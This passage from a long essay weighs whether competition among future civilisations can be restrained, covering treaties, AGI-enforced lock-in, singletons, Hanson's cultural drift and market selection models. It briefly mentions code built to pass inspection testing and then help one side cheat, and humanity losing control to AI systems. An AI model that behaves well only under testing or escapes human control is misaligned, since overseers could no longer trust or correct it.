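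Keeping an agreement is harder still. If the first country receives 60% of the land, it can use its gains to grow stronger and then demand the rest. The second country foresees this and may prefer to fight now. One remedy is for each country to deposit a large sum that it forfeits if it breaks the agreement, as the political scientist Jon Hovi and his colleagues proposed for climate treaties. Rivals could also jointly build robots that would enforce the agreement whatever either side later wants.

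Each side would then have to trust the other not to hide a flaw in the robots. The Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers try to write malicious code that looks innocent, posed a similar problem in 2015. Contestants had to write software for a nuclear disarmament inspection that would behave properly during testing and then help one side cheat. The winning program changed how much of the data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material would pass as a warhead and a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

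Some writers expect *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people can, to make promises much easier to keep. Two AI systems could show each other their code and prove that they will do as they say. Assadi is not convinced, because AI systems that resemble today's neural networks may understand their own workings no better than we understand our brains. The philosopher William MacAskill is more hopeful in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He describes two countries that design all their military and police machines to obey a treaty, and check each other's machines before relying on them. The checking requires researchers to learn to read a trained network's goals from its internal workings, which he thinks is possible at least in principle. (Agreements among AI developers face the same problems of information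 and trust.)

Rivals will also find it easier to agree if they have less to gain by fighting. Suppose a ruler's satisfaction rises by one point each time her wealth doubles, and death and bare subsistence both count as zero. At twice subsistence she has one point and would accept a risk of death of up to 50% to double her wealth. At 1,024 times subsistence she has ten points and would accept a risk of only about 9% to reach eleven. Greater wealth therefore makes her more willing to settle. But Assadi notes that this depends on how quickly present-day humans become satisfied, and their successors may have different minds. An agent that wants as many descendants as possible, for example, may never be satisfied.

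Moral views might also become more alike. Many political disagreements may be about facts, which better research could settle. There may be moral truths that future people will discover, as they will discover truths about physics. Even if there are none, people who think carefully about what they want may still reach the same moral views. Assadi treats these as possibilities and doesn't rely on any of them.

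### When defence beats attack

The sea long protected the hunter-gatherers of remote islands from farmers, and space may offer similar protection. The expansion of the universe will eventually make it impossible for rivals to cross from one group of galaxies to another, but not for tens of billions of years.

Distance could help much sooner if a star system turns out to be far easier to hold than to capture. In the past, castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers learned to overcome them. MacAskill thinks that advanced technology could make the defenders' advantage permanent, so the first distribution of star systems might last indefinitely. Nearly everything could then stay with the strongest groups of the time if people settled systems first come, first served, or with the richest if governments auctioned them. He also thinks this first distribution may come surprisingly soon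 after AGI. By his estimate, the Sun's total energy output over minutes or hours would be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it.

A strong defence against conquest would weaken Bostrom's argument that only a singleton can control evolution. In his example, a power that taxes to support hobbyists falls behind its neighbour in wealth. But if the neighbour cannot take its territory, it can keep its taxes and its hobbyists indefinitely, though it still loses the race for unclaimed resources. Bostrom already counts a stable alliance as a singleton, so defence is the only one of Assadi's three conditions that clearly goes beyond Bostrom's argument.

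Nobody knows whether space favours defenders. Carlsmith says people often tell him confidently that it does, but he doesn't share their confidence. If they are wrong, a peaceful civilisation would have to match the weapons of any neighbour that loved weapons for their own sake, and no treaty could end that arms race.

### How likely it is that all three fail

Assadi turns his three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

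P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no strong defence | neither of the others)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that no world government will arise, a 50% chance that strong coordination will then be missing too, and a 50% chance that defence will have no strong advantage if both are missing. The bound is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. If there is also a 10% chance that humanity will die out first or lose control to AI systems, the figure falls to 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135.

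Assadi uses the numbers to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility, and does not recommend any in particular. To get the bound below 1%, one would need to be roughly 80% sure of each condition, even assuming the earlier ones had failed, since 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. The true probability could be well above the bound, because a world government might exist and fail to control competition. If that happened in a quarter of the cases with a world government, the probability would rise from 15% to 25%.

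But the bound holds only if an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are missing. Assadi makes a weaker claim, that it is difficult to see how else humanity could avoid one. Humanity might avoid one in at least a few other ways. The things people value may not put anyone at a disadvantage, in which case competition would continue without driving out those things. Technology may keep changing which practices win, so that no set of them has time to take over. Nobody would have chosen that outcome either, but competition would not have pushed the world steadily in one direction. The heirs of the fastest growers may keep losing interest in growth. And a handful of narrow agreements might be enough if only a few practices cause most of the harm.

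Any of these could last for a million years, though that would be surprising. For someone who thinks that the absence of all three conditions leads to an evolutionary future 80% of the time, the bound falls from 0.15 to 0.12, or to 0.108 after accounting for the chance of extinction. With 50% instead of 80%, the final bound is about 0.07. Assadi's broader point still holds after these corrections, because 7% is too much to ignore.

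All three conditions also have to last. A world government that forms in this century and collapses in the next would not count as one in this calculation.

### How a choice could be made to last

Rulers have often tried to settle the future and have mostly failed. MacAskill says they fail because they die, cannot choose the next generation's values, and cannot build institutions that will reliably carry out their wishes after their death. He thinks AGI could remove all three limits.

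*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how an institution could do this. In MacAskill's summary, a dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AGI to understand it and want to enforce it. It builds police and military machines that obey the same constitution and stop anyone from building disloyal ones. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single accident can destroy them all. The AGI systems that do the daily work may drift as they learn, so the dominant power periodically loads the original AGI to check their decisions. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could ask the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant.

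Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use "lock-in" for any event that greatly narrows the range of likely outcomes, even if society keeps changing afterwards. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China dominates the world after someone builds a superintelligent AI system that does what its makers want. Either country's government might change a great deal over the following centuries, but the long-run outcome might still depend on which country won.

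Very long lives could have a similar effect. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. A ruler who preferred to retire could design successors who shared his values. He could also design citizens who sincerely approved of the regime, which then wouldn't need secret police. Some people might fix their own beliefs. A zealot, for example, might make himself unable to doubt his religion if he could.

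Fewer shocks would upset such arrangements, because a civilisation that has invented nearly everything it can will have no more industrial revolutions. MacAskill also thinks rulers could start with much less than permanent control. If they can secure ten years in power, they can use those to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

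The argument depends on how quickly the rulers' risk of losing power falls. If the risk stays at 10% per period of about a thousand years, they have a 35% chance of still being in charge after ten periods, and they will almost certainly lose power eventually. If the risk starts at 10% and halves with each new period, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas's *The Choice Transition* (2024) places this idea in a much longer history. Physics gave rise to biological evolution, and evolution gave rise to human culture, without anything looking ahead to what would come next. Humans can look ahead, but so far they do it well mainly for projects such as buildings and vaccination campaigns. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas call an effort to bring about large-scale outcomes *deliberate steering* if it is farsighted enough to anticipate how new forces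 will interact. Their "Choice Transition" is the change to a world in which deliberate steering has enough influence over new forces that they don't displace it.

For this to happen, a sufficiently powerful agent or coalition has to foresee the forces that might displace it, care about the distant future, and be able to coordinate its actions. Many groups with different aims could do it if they were good enough at spotting dangers and agreeing to avoid them, and Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think a democracy with well-informed voters could qualify. They think some agent will very likely make such a transition at some point.

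Cotton-Barratt and Douglas also describe how AI could hinder the transition. A company today can make money while following its owners' values, partly because its competitors can't instantly expand to take its customers and partly because its competitors' staff have consciences. Companies run by AI systems might have neither limitation, which would make it harder for anyone to pursue anything except growth. They suspect that this would delay the transition more than prevent it, since the companies would probably still work for somebody who could make agreements. Their argument assumes that the owners keep control of these companies.

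### Whether the values would really stay fixed

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson objects that immortality does not make values stable or power secure. Until recently biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete all the time. Firms, clubs and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but programmers keep altering it, and it tends to get worse until somebody replaces it.

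These examples count against relying on immortality alone, but the proposal in *AGI and Lock-in* does not do that. A club's values change because new members replace the old ones and the founders are no longer there to object. A government that could reload its founders would still have them there to object. The more serious difficulty is that a reloaded AGI trained this century would know nothing about inventions made ten thousand years later. To decide whether some new kind of mind has rights under the constitution, it would first have to learn a great deal, and that learning might change its values. The government could erase it after every ruling and start afresh, but then whoever briefed it would hold much of the power.

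Even a writer sympathetic to the case has admitted that it needs more work. *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, describes lock-in as one of the weakest parts of the writer's series on why this century may matter more than any other, and calls the series' main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

Hanson also doubts that anybody will take over the world. He thinks the only scenario in MacAskill's book that could produce a takeover is one in which a single AI system improves itself extremely fast, and he finds that unlikely. MacAskill makes a somewhat weaker assumption in his later Forethought essay. He argues that if AI made growth accelerate sharply, one country or alliance could turn even a small lead into a decisive advantage. The acceleration would still have to be very uneven.

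If some power did come to rule everything that began on Earth, Hanson expects it to meet aliens in roughly a billion years and have to compete again. Assadi sets this problem aside. Carlsmith guesses that life is so rare that no aliens are within reach, but he admits that a civilisation that had restrained its own growth would lose to a fully grown, power-maximising one if they met. A choice that held for a billion years would still last several hundred thousand times longer than any human institution has so far.

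Competition could also continue inside a singleton. A reader of *The Choice Transition* argued that deliberate steering would have to control all competition forever, including competition within its own decision-making. People and machines learn by trying things and keeping what works, so selection can return wherever a civilisation still wants to improve something. The ministries of a world government would compete for budgets, and officials who wanted power for its own sake might win promotion over those who cared about the constitution.

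The reply is that a singleton doesn't have to control everything, just as a dog breeder can shape a breed without controlling every gene. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas require only that new forces do not gain great influence before the people steering have understood and accepted them. This answer works for slow changes that somebody notices in time. It is less reassuring if the officials' own values drift, because they may then see nothing wrong.

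Settlers in distant galaxies would be harder still to supervise. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could give all its colonists a basic desire to obey its fundamental laws, one of which would require them to pass that desire on to their descendants. The laws would also require stricter checks as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero. As with rulers trying to hold on to power, the risk would have to fall quickly. A singleton could put off settling space until it was sure it could achieve this, since with no rivals it would have no reason to hurry.

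### The dangers of central control

Any power able to stop competition everywhere could also do terrible things everywhere. By Assadi's definition, a small group that made its own values permanent would have prevented an evolutionary future, but almost everyone might be worse off than under unchecked competition.

In a passage that Assadi quotes, the economist Bryan Caplan describes a global totalitarian state as the worst case for human freedom. Its leaders would have no outside example of a better life, and they could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anybody. Past dictatorships had to allow some change to keep up with their rivals, but this one could follow the much easier rule of avoiding all change. Bostrom also warns, at the end of his argument for a singleton, that it could increase the risk of permanent worldwide oppression.

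MacAskill adds that the people most likely to become dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, so the results could be much worse than under a ruler picked at random. A dictator would also face no pressure to defend his moral views in debate. Even without a dictator, a generation that could design its successors might stop moral progress by accident, if progress depends on young people growing up to disagree with their parents. A permanent choice also gives enormous power to the people who make it and leaves everyone born later with much less. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas quote the writer C. S. Lewis, who argued that if one age gained the power to make its descendants whatever it pleased, those descendants would be weaker, however wonderful the machines it left them.

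Carlsmith warns that central control could also fail in more ordinary ways, through incompetence, uniformity or an end to discovery. He compares the danger to guilds and monopolies that do poor work while keeping out anyone who might do better, and to the Greek god Cronus, who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. People who argue for more control usually imagine the version they would like best, but they may well get a different one. Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures would require a good deal of restraint, at least on agents with power-maximizing values, because no agreement will satisfy an agent that wants only to consume.

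MacAskill's book proposes a "long reflection", perhaps lasting many centuries, in which humanity would be safe from disaster and could debate what a good life is before doing anything irreversible. It also suggests international rules to prevent any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson thinks the regulators themselves are the main danger, because an organisation strong enough to enforce these proposals would be strong enough to fix its own values in place, which is what MacAskill is trying to prevent. Hanson accepts that competition may make values converge in the long run, but guesses that they would converge much faster under a central regulator.

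MacAskill acknowledges part of the problem, which he calls the "lock-in paradox", since people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in. He answers that leaving everything alone is no safer, because the ideologies best at gaining military power and eliminating rivals would eventually suppress the others and could then lock in their own values. Bostrom's minimal singleton is another partial answer, since a body that only prevents conquest and enforces a few basic laws would impose less on people. It would still need enough force to defeat every challenger, and its limits would depend on its leaders' willingness to respect them.

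Suppose a campaign for world government would lower the chance of an evolutionary future from 15% to 5%, but raise the chance of permanent tyranny from 2% to 8%. The campaign would be worth attempting only if the tyranny were less than about 1.7 times as bad as the evolutionary future. Nobody knows the actual probabilities, or how bad an evolutionary future would be. Assadi suggests that promoting agreements among many powers may be more promising than promoting a world government. Agreements concentrate less power, although they are easier to break.

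Assadi also cautions that the worry about competition is most serious if leaders' decisions have little influence on history, in which case their decisions to restrain competition may have little influence too. Restraint could still succeed, because decisions can matter much more at some times than at others, and one such time may be when one country is far ahead of the rest.

Hanson suspects that many people want regulators to limit competition because they are sure their present values are the best and fear that those values would lose. He credits MacAskill with being less sure. Someone who doubts that today's values are the best has less reason to protect them from competition, and may even want competition to test them.

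## The case for letting selection decide

Someone who doubts that today's values are the best may prefer to test them through competition, but people who trust competition do so for different reasons. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that competition between groups produces workable institutions that nobody could have designed. Hanson, in writings from 2024 onwards, argues that selection among cultures has become too weak to keep them working. The British philosopher Nick Land and some of the technology enthusiasts who call themselves accelerationists go much further, holding that whatever wins deserves to win. Hayek's argument doesn't support that conclusion. In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), he used the long survival of cockroaches to illustrate why traditions that survive aren't necessarily good.

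### Rules that nobody designed

To plan a country's wheat harvest, a ministry would have to know which fields flood in spring and which mechanic can repair an old harvester. Only people on the spot know such things, and Hayek observed that prices let them act on this knowledge without reporting it to anybody. He thought customs and laws also contain more knowledge than any one person has. Some groups began to respect property, keep promises and deal honestly with strangers, perhaps for reasons that had nothing to do with trade. They could then trade more widely, so they grew richer and more numerous, and other groups copied them, joined them or dwindled. Nobody had to understand why the rules worked. The caribou hunters who chose their hunting grounds by divination didn't understand why their method worked either, and a sensible reformer who talked them out of it might have left them with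 less food.

Hayek concluded that people who cannot see what a rule is for should not assume it is useless. He still thought people could criticise and improve individual rules, as long as they judged each one by how well it fit with the others.

Groups can only evolve rules like these if their members share them and somebody enforces them, as Alexander explains in *Studies On Slack*. Foxes that breed too fast eat all the rabbits and then starve. They never evolve restraint, because a restrained fox leaves fewer cubs than its neighbours and no rule binds them all. Cells in a body do show restraint, because they start with the same genes, which make dangerous cells destroy themselves, and because the immune system attacks cells that multiply anyway. Bodies that control their cells badly die of cancer, so selection between bodies improves the rules. In the same way, societies with laws against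 theft and murder tend to outcompete societies without them.

Even then, selection prepares a population only for dangers it meets often. Alexander imagines a planet where very rare solar flares kill every unshielded animal, and a shield raises an animal's energy needs by 1%. Between flares the unshielded animals take over, so the next flare kills nearly all the animals. Anybody in charge who knew about the flares would tell every animal to keep its shield. Hayek's argument is therefore a good reason to respect old rules about common problems, such as debt and inheritance, but a much weaker reason to trust old rules about new weapons.

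### Hanson's argument that culture is drifting

Hanson agrees that copying and selection produced most of what people call progress, but he thinks the process has stopped working for an important part of culture. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, which a blogger wrote after interviewing him, quotes his explanation. He distinguishes practices that one person or firm can change alone from norms that people must change together. A firm can adopt new software on its own, and competition tests so many such changes that technology and business practice improve at a record rate. But a couple can't decide on their own how long everybody stays in education. Hanson compares shared norms to the features that define a biological species, which evolve faster with many small species than with a few large ones.

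Hanson thinks several things have weakened selection on shared norms at once. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and elites around the world now share something close to a single culture. Because of peace, wealth and medicine, cultures rarely die, so bad norms no longer disappear along with the people who hold them. Norms also change faster from within, because people admire activists who overturn them, and activists mostly demand changes unrelated to what would help a culture last. The conditions around cultures change faster too, as the world economy doubles in less than twenty years. Hanson calls the result *cultural drift*, meaning cultural change that selection does not keep useful.

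A simple model shows how these changes combine. Suppose that in each generation internal change moves a culture's norms d units further from what would work best, changes in the surroundings add another e units, and selection removes a share s of the existing gap. The gap settles where the additions equal the removals:

gap = (d + e) / s

If d and e are both 1 and s is 20%, the gap settles at 10 units. If d and e both double and s falls to 4%, it settles at 100. The gap is smaller than the model predicts if the changes go in random directions, because some of them cancel out. The model also leaves out people who notice the gap and close it on purpose. One of Hanson's readers made this objection, arguing that a society with vaccines and modern crops doesn't need plagues and famines to correct its mistakes.

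Hanson's main evidence is the worldwide fall in birth rates. In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* he argues that healthy species don't decline in times of peace and plenty. He lists nine reasons why habits that once helped people leave descendants might now have the opposite effect. For example, people who seek status now spend longer in education and move to cities, and pensions have replaced children as security in old age. Rapid change could make habits harmful in this way even in a healthy culture, but Hanson claims that a healthy culture would correct them much sooner. He puts the difference at a factor of about 5.5, so a correction that once took 50 years would now take about 275. This estimate carries little weight, because it is the median answer from five AI language models and no one has measured the difference.

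If birth rates stay low, Hanson expects the world's population to fall and innovation to stop in roughly 50 to 100 years. Standard growth models tie innovation to the number of people, which he says in the interview *robin hanson on cultural evolution* led him to focus on fertility. Insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), would then repopulate the world. In a 2024 talk he said that the Amish and Mennonites double in number every twenty years and would come to dominate within a few centuries. As with the Hutterites, this assumes that their children stay in the community.

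*Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, a response to the talk, asks why any of this is a problem if one views culture from the outside, as Hanson recommends. If more fertile cultures replace less fertile ones, selection is working normally. Hanson replied that people value things about their culture that its replacement would destroy, just as Romans who liked their culture had reason to prevent its fall. He added that the fall of a global culture would be destructive almost everywhere. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on what people value now, so it gives no outside standard for judging cultures. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* describes a related circularity, in which the wish to protect parts of a culture from selection may be what makes the culture unfit.

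Critics also dispute whether selection has become weak at all. Small families may have spread because people copied those they admired, and a norm that spreads by copying is fit in one sense even if the people who hold it have few children. Brian Tomasik, who writes the website Reducing Suffering, describes ideas as competing for attention and adapting to human tastes. That competition may be as strong as ever, even though selection among whole peoples has weakened. One reader compared small families to a peacock's tail, which helps the bird attract mates but makes it harder for him to survive. Hanson answers that a lineage without adaptive behaviour soon ends, so anyone with long-term goals for their descendants has to care whether their behaviour is adaptive.

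Hanson's forecast about innovation is more doubtful. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two leading scholars of cultural evolution, think that universities and other specialised institutions have made discovery less dependent on the number of people, and that each additional person adds less than the one before. Boyd says he would worry more if there were only 100,000 people. Hanson replied that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics, but Charles Jones, the economist whose model Hanson cites, says his own results are not a forecast. Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going, though he doubts it will arrive in time. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* finds this too pessimistic given recent progress, but adds that AI wouldn't correct cultural drift itself and might make it worse.

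Hanson wants people to intervene in how selection works. He warns that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. New subcultures are unlikely to be enough, because their members' children tend to join the global culture unless the group is very insular. He proposes letting foundations reinvest all their profits indefinitely, as Christiano's patient investor would. He says the law has prevented this, and such foundations would otherwise grow until investors had reason to care about the distant future. He also favours an extreme change in global governance. His case for stronger selection therefore depends on people designing it, although he has warned that powerful regulators might fix their own values in place.

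### Whether winning shows that something is good

In Carlsmith's summary, Land thinks that capitalism tends by nature towards the pursuit of power for its own sake, and that this tendency is already at work in society. The founders of *effective accelerationism*, a movement that began online in 2022, were more optimistic. They welcomed technological competition as part of a tendency in the universe towards larger and more intelligent civilisations, whether or not their members are biological. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin had earlier given a religious version, in which evolution leads to a final union with God that he called the Omega Point.

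A defender of letting selection decide can point out that human values are also products of selection. If kindness and curiosity exist because they helped our ancestors, someone who objects to what selection produces next seems to be criticising a later product of selection on the basis of an earlier one. But that person can still reasonably object, just as a woman who learned arithmetic from her parents can use it to find a mistake in their accounts.

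Bostrom imagines a plague that kills every mammal. The plague would have proved fitter than its victims, but that wouldn't make the outcome good. An accelerationist might answer that a plague is mindless and that only intelligent competitors deserve to win. In that case he values intelligence, and winning matters to him only as a sign of it. He would also have to say whether the economy Bostrom imagines, which is highly intelligent but has no consciousness, deserves to win.

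Who wins also depends on the rules. Muir bred violent hens when he selected individual birds and peaceful hens when he selected whole cages, and it would be odd to say that each kind deserved to win in its own experiment. Bostrom likewise thinks it misleading to describe his proposed taxes and subsidies as help for the unfit, because who counts as fit depends on the rules. If winning were enough to deserve victory, a world government that abolished competition would deserve its victory as much as any empire or firm.

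### What a fully competitive world would contain

People can reject Land's conclusion and still hope that competition would preserve much of what they value because it is useful. Carlsmith thinks that people who fear power-maximizing agents may underrate the worlds such agents would create. To build spaceships and solve new problems, the agents would need great intelligence and would have to keep learning. Whether anything else of value survived would depend on whether it helped them compete and whether something that used fewer resources could do the same job.

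Consciousness may come with intelligence. An agent that competes with others needs a model of the world that includes itself, and Carlsmith considers it an open question whether every mind with such a model is conscious to some degree. If every such mind is, a competitor could not save resources by doing without consciousness. But Bostrom argues that something can be complex without being conscious, because corporations and states are extremely complex and people generally assume that they have no experiences beyond those of their members. A network of rented modules might resemble a corporation whose staff aren't conscious either.

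It is harder to argue that successful competitors will feel pleasure. Pleasure helps animals learn, since an animal that enjoys a food will look for more of it. If pleasure is part of getting what one wants, successful competitors will have some. Carlsmith finds this less convincing than the argument about consciousness. A signal that involves no feeling might guide behaviour just as well, and some problems don't require learning from experience. In an example from Reducing Suffering, someone wants to make 2 + x − x² as large as possible. She can try many values of x, or she can set the slope, 1 − 2x, to zero and find at once that x should be ½. An agent that could calculate most of its decisions this way would have less need for rewards.

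Cooperation is much more likely to survive. Stewart (2019), in *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity*, argues that selection drove the growth in the size of cooperative units because their members can specialise and control more resources together. Bostrom expects this growth to end in a singleton. Free riding is the usual obstacle to cooperation, but Stewart thinks groups overcome it through *management*, a power within the group that rewards members who contribute and suppresses those who don't. He expects that selection alone will not take the trend further, and that humanity will have to continue it deliberately. One difficulty is that a worldwide organisation would have no rival of its own size, so competition between groups could no longer improve it.

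Cooperation that evolves under competition may also be brutal. *Studies On Slack* describes an experiment in which scientists killed off groups of insects that grew too numerous, hoping to breed insects that had fewer young. Instead, the insects evolved to eat one another's young, which kept the groups small while leaving room for their own. Cooperation also benefits agents mainly when they can help or harm each other. Tomasik expects cooperation to persist among the powerful, but he is unsure whether compassion for the powerless, such as animals, will last. He thinks patient altruists of the kind Christiano describes could preserve some of that compassion, but would probably remain a minority.

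Bostrom points out that many apparently useless habits, such as play and art, already existed in the Pleistocene, the period that included the last ice ages. The modern wealth of the dreamtime therefore can't fully explain them. Kittens learn to hunt by playing, though a mind that could copy skills from another might not need to practise. Play and art might also survive as *costly signals*, like the peacock's tail.

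Suppose other animals treat any animal that puts on a lavish display as a strong ally, and this treatment is worth 10 units of food to it. Displaying uses 6 units of a strong animal's food and 14 of a weak one's. Only strong animals gain by displaying, so the display is a reliable sign of strength. Now suppose an inspector will examine an animal in exchange for 1 unit of food and always reports the truth. A strong animal gains 9 units by giving the inspector food but only 4 by displaying, while a weak animal gains nothing from an inspection. Strong animals therefore stop displaying, even though strength is as hard to fake as before.

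Auditing firms might serve as inspectors among Bostrom's advanced minds, but everyone would have to trust them. If rivals suspect the firms of taking bribes, a display that everyone can see for themselves may remain useful. But the display might be no more valuable than a potlatch, and Bostrom asks whether future signals would be more like a nightingale's song or a toad's croak.

Some people hope that efficiency will also produce beauty. A gazelle, for example, is graceful partly because it has to escape predators. Carlsmith is doubtful, because missiles and factories are also built for function, and he doesn't find them especially beautiful.

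Competition might at least keep the world varied. As agents adapt to one another, each new strategy may create an opening for another, as in an ecosystem. Carlsmith thinks this could make a competitive world more interesting than one full of paperclips. But competition can also reward uniformity. Bostrom's mental modules would earn more by following a common standard, because they could work with more partners. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* suggests that by 1870 states everywhere felt they had to copy Britain to survive. If so, competition between states helped create the single world culture that Hanson blames for weakening selection.

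Carlsmith suggests that a world shaped by unrestrained competition might resemble wild nature, with some things to admire and others to deplore. He also thinks a terrible result is plausible enough that nobody should simply let such competition happen.

### When competition is too strong

Very strong selection can even prevent the fittest competitors from appearing. *Studies On Slack* imagines a planet of eyeless animals on which an eye needs three parts, which must evolve in order, each through a series of rare mutations. Each part requires the animal to eat 1% more, and none is useful without the other two. An animal with all three would be far fitter than its competitors. But if the fittest always survive and the least fit always die, animals with only the first part die out before their descendants can acquire the others. Eyes can evolve only where selection is weaker, for example while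 animals are spreading into empty land after a disaster.

Suppose a family line has one of the three parts of an eye and a one in a thousand chance of acquiring the next part in each generation. If competition eliminates the line after ten generations, its chance of acquiring that part is about 1%. If the line survives for a thousand generations, the chance is about 63%. If each line has the same amount of time again to acquire the last part, the chance of acquiring both is about 0.01% for the line under strong competition and 40% for the longer-lived line. Selection can also be too weak. Without any selection, an animal with a complete eye would leave no more descendants than its blind neighbours, and eyes would not spread.

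Eyes on Earth didn't face this problem, because half an eye was already quite useful, as Scientific American's *The Eye* points out. The argument applies only to improvements whose early stages are a net disadvantage, and some human projects are like this. A scientist whose job comes up for review every year may do better to publish five fashionable papers than to begin a long project that might lead to a great discovery. Alexander also suggests that Japan's tariffs on foreign cars after the Second World War gave Nissan and Toyota time to develop better production methods. Toyota then competed successfully in America and eventually forced American firms to improve. He offers this history tentatively, and a protected firm can just as easily keep making bad cars.

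A scientist can't create this slack alone, because she will lose her job to colleagues who publish more. But a university can give her tenure, and if universities with tenure produce better research, competition among universities may spread the practice. The eye example therefore counts against making competition as fierce as possible, but not against Hayek's view that groups can discover good rules by competing.

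### Whether ending competition would end suffering

*Reducing Suffering* traces all the world's suffering to Darwinian competition. Pain evolved as animals began to learn, because it taught them what to avoid. Most animals still fall victim to predators or parasites. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might therefore want to end the competition, even if that meant giving up almost anything else.

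Tomasik thinks that ending Darwinian competition on a large scale would probably not end suffering. A civilisation with a single government might simulate Earth's evolutionary past, perhaps on an astronomical scale, in enough detail that the simulated animals suffered. It might also create minds that learn from something like pain, because suffering seems to be an important part of rapid learning even when there are no rivals. Without competitors, it could let those minds learn more slowly and perhaps suffer less. Tomasik would on the whole be more hopeful about a future without such competition, but how much suffering it contained would depend on what its designers chose to build.

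## Does competition eliminate the less fit? Evidence from firms, markets and experiments

People who fear strong competition and people who welcome it mostly agree that an agent with a burden its rivals avoid will shrink, change its ways or disappear. Economists and psychologists have tested this with models of traders, records of factories and banks, and laboratory games. Studies that follow firms or fortunes as they grow and fail can detect elimination. Experiments that keep the same people throughout cannot, but they can show whether people conform when they have rivals, or copy whoever earned most.

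### Traders who are wrong about the odds

Selection ought to work well in financial markets, since a trader who misjudges the odds loses money directly to someone who judges them better. According to the *market selection hypothesis*, such traders eventually lose nearly all their wealth, and prices come to reflect accurate beliefs. The best-known work on the hypothesis consists of mathematical proofs, which make assumptions about how traders behave but don't test whether real traders behave that way.

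In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) consider a simple market in which either event A or event B happens in every period. Traders can buy one security that pays out only after A and another that pays out only after B. Each trader spends a fixed share of her wealth and divides the rest between the two securities according to how likely she thinks each event is.

Suppose the events are equally likely and one trader knows it, while another, equally rich and equally thrifty, thinks A has a 60% chance. The mistaken trader's wealth relative to her rival's rises by a fifth each time A happens, because she bet 60% on it instead of 50%, and falls by a fifth each time B happens. One rise and one fall together reduce it by 4%, since 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. After 100 periods with equal numbers of each event, she has 13% as much as her rival.

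Luck can keep the mistaken trader ahead for a long time. She is ahead after the 100 periods if A happens at least 56 times, which has a chance of about 14%. After 400 periods, her chance of being ahead is about 2%.

Traders also differ in how much they save. Blume and Easley combine saving and accuracy in a *survival index*:

survival index = log β − Σ p log(p / q)

Here β is the trader's discount factor, which in this example equals the share of her wealth that she reinvests each period. The true probability of an event is p, the probability she gives it is q, and Σ sums over all events. The sum is zero for a trader whose beliefs are correct and grows as her beliefs become less accurate. Any trader whose index is lower than another trader's eventually has almost nothing left to spend.

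For the trader who believes in 60%, the sum is about 0.02. If she reinvests 98% of her wealth and the accurate trader reinvests only 95%, her index is about −0.041 and the accurate trader's is about −0.051. The mistaken trader therefore ends up with nearly all the wealth, and prices come to reflect a 60% chance of an event that happens half the time. Christiano's patient investors could likewise win while being wrong about many things.

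Earlier proofs reached different conclusions partly because they treated saving differently. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) starts from a 1992 result about traders who all save by the same rule. Those who maximise the expected logarithm of their next outcome eventually hold all the wealth, but if nobody does this, the richest traders need not be the best predictors. Sandroni let traders choose how much to save, and proved that among those with the same discount factor, the ones who predict accurately prosper most.

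Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found that this depends on *complete markets*, in which traders can bet on every possible event. In such markets, only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives. If some bets are unavailable, as when nobody will insure a worker against losing her job, other preferences can matter too and the hypothesis fails. For example, a trader who overestimates the return on her shares might save more because of her mistake.

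The wealth dynamics closely resemble the growth formula for competing types. Norman shows that, under certain assumptions including logarithmic utility, traders' shares of consumption follow the *replicator dynamics*. In these standard equations of evolutionary game theory, a type's share grows when it does better than average.

Selection among traders can even make prices less accurate. Suppose one trader thinks an event has a 41% chance and another thinks 60%, when the truth is 50%. While they are equally rich, the price reflects the average of their beliefs, 50.5%. The trader who believes 41% is slightly closer to the truth, so she eventually holds almost all the wealth and the price moves towards 41%. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes this criticism of the standard models, in which selection leaves only the most accurate trader, so opposite errors no longer cancel out.

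A mistaken trader may also keep moving prices after she has lost nearly all her wealth. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2006) showed that this can happen, though economists had long assumed that traders lose their influence along with their wealth. The 2004 draft by Kogan and colleagues gives the example of a share that will pay a dividend between 0 and 1, where very low dividends are rare. Investors would badly need money if the dividend turned out to be tiny, so a claim that pays only in that case is expensive, and even small purchases raise its price a great deal. Under the draft's formulas, a trader with about 0.3% of all wealth can roughly halve the price of the share by buying claims to nearly everything it would pay in the worst cases.

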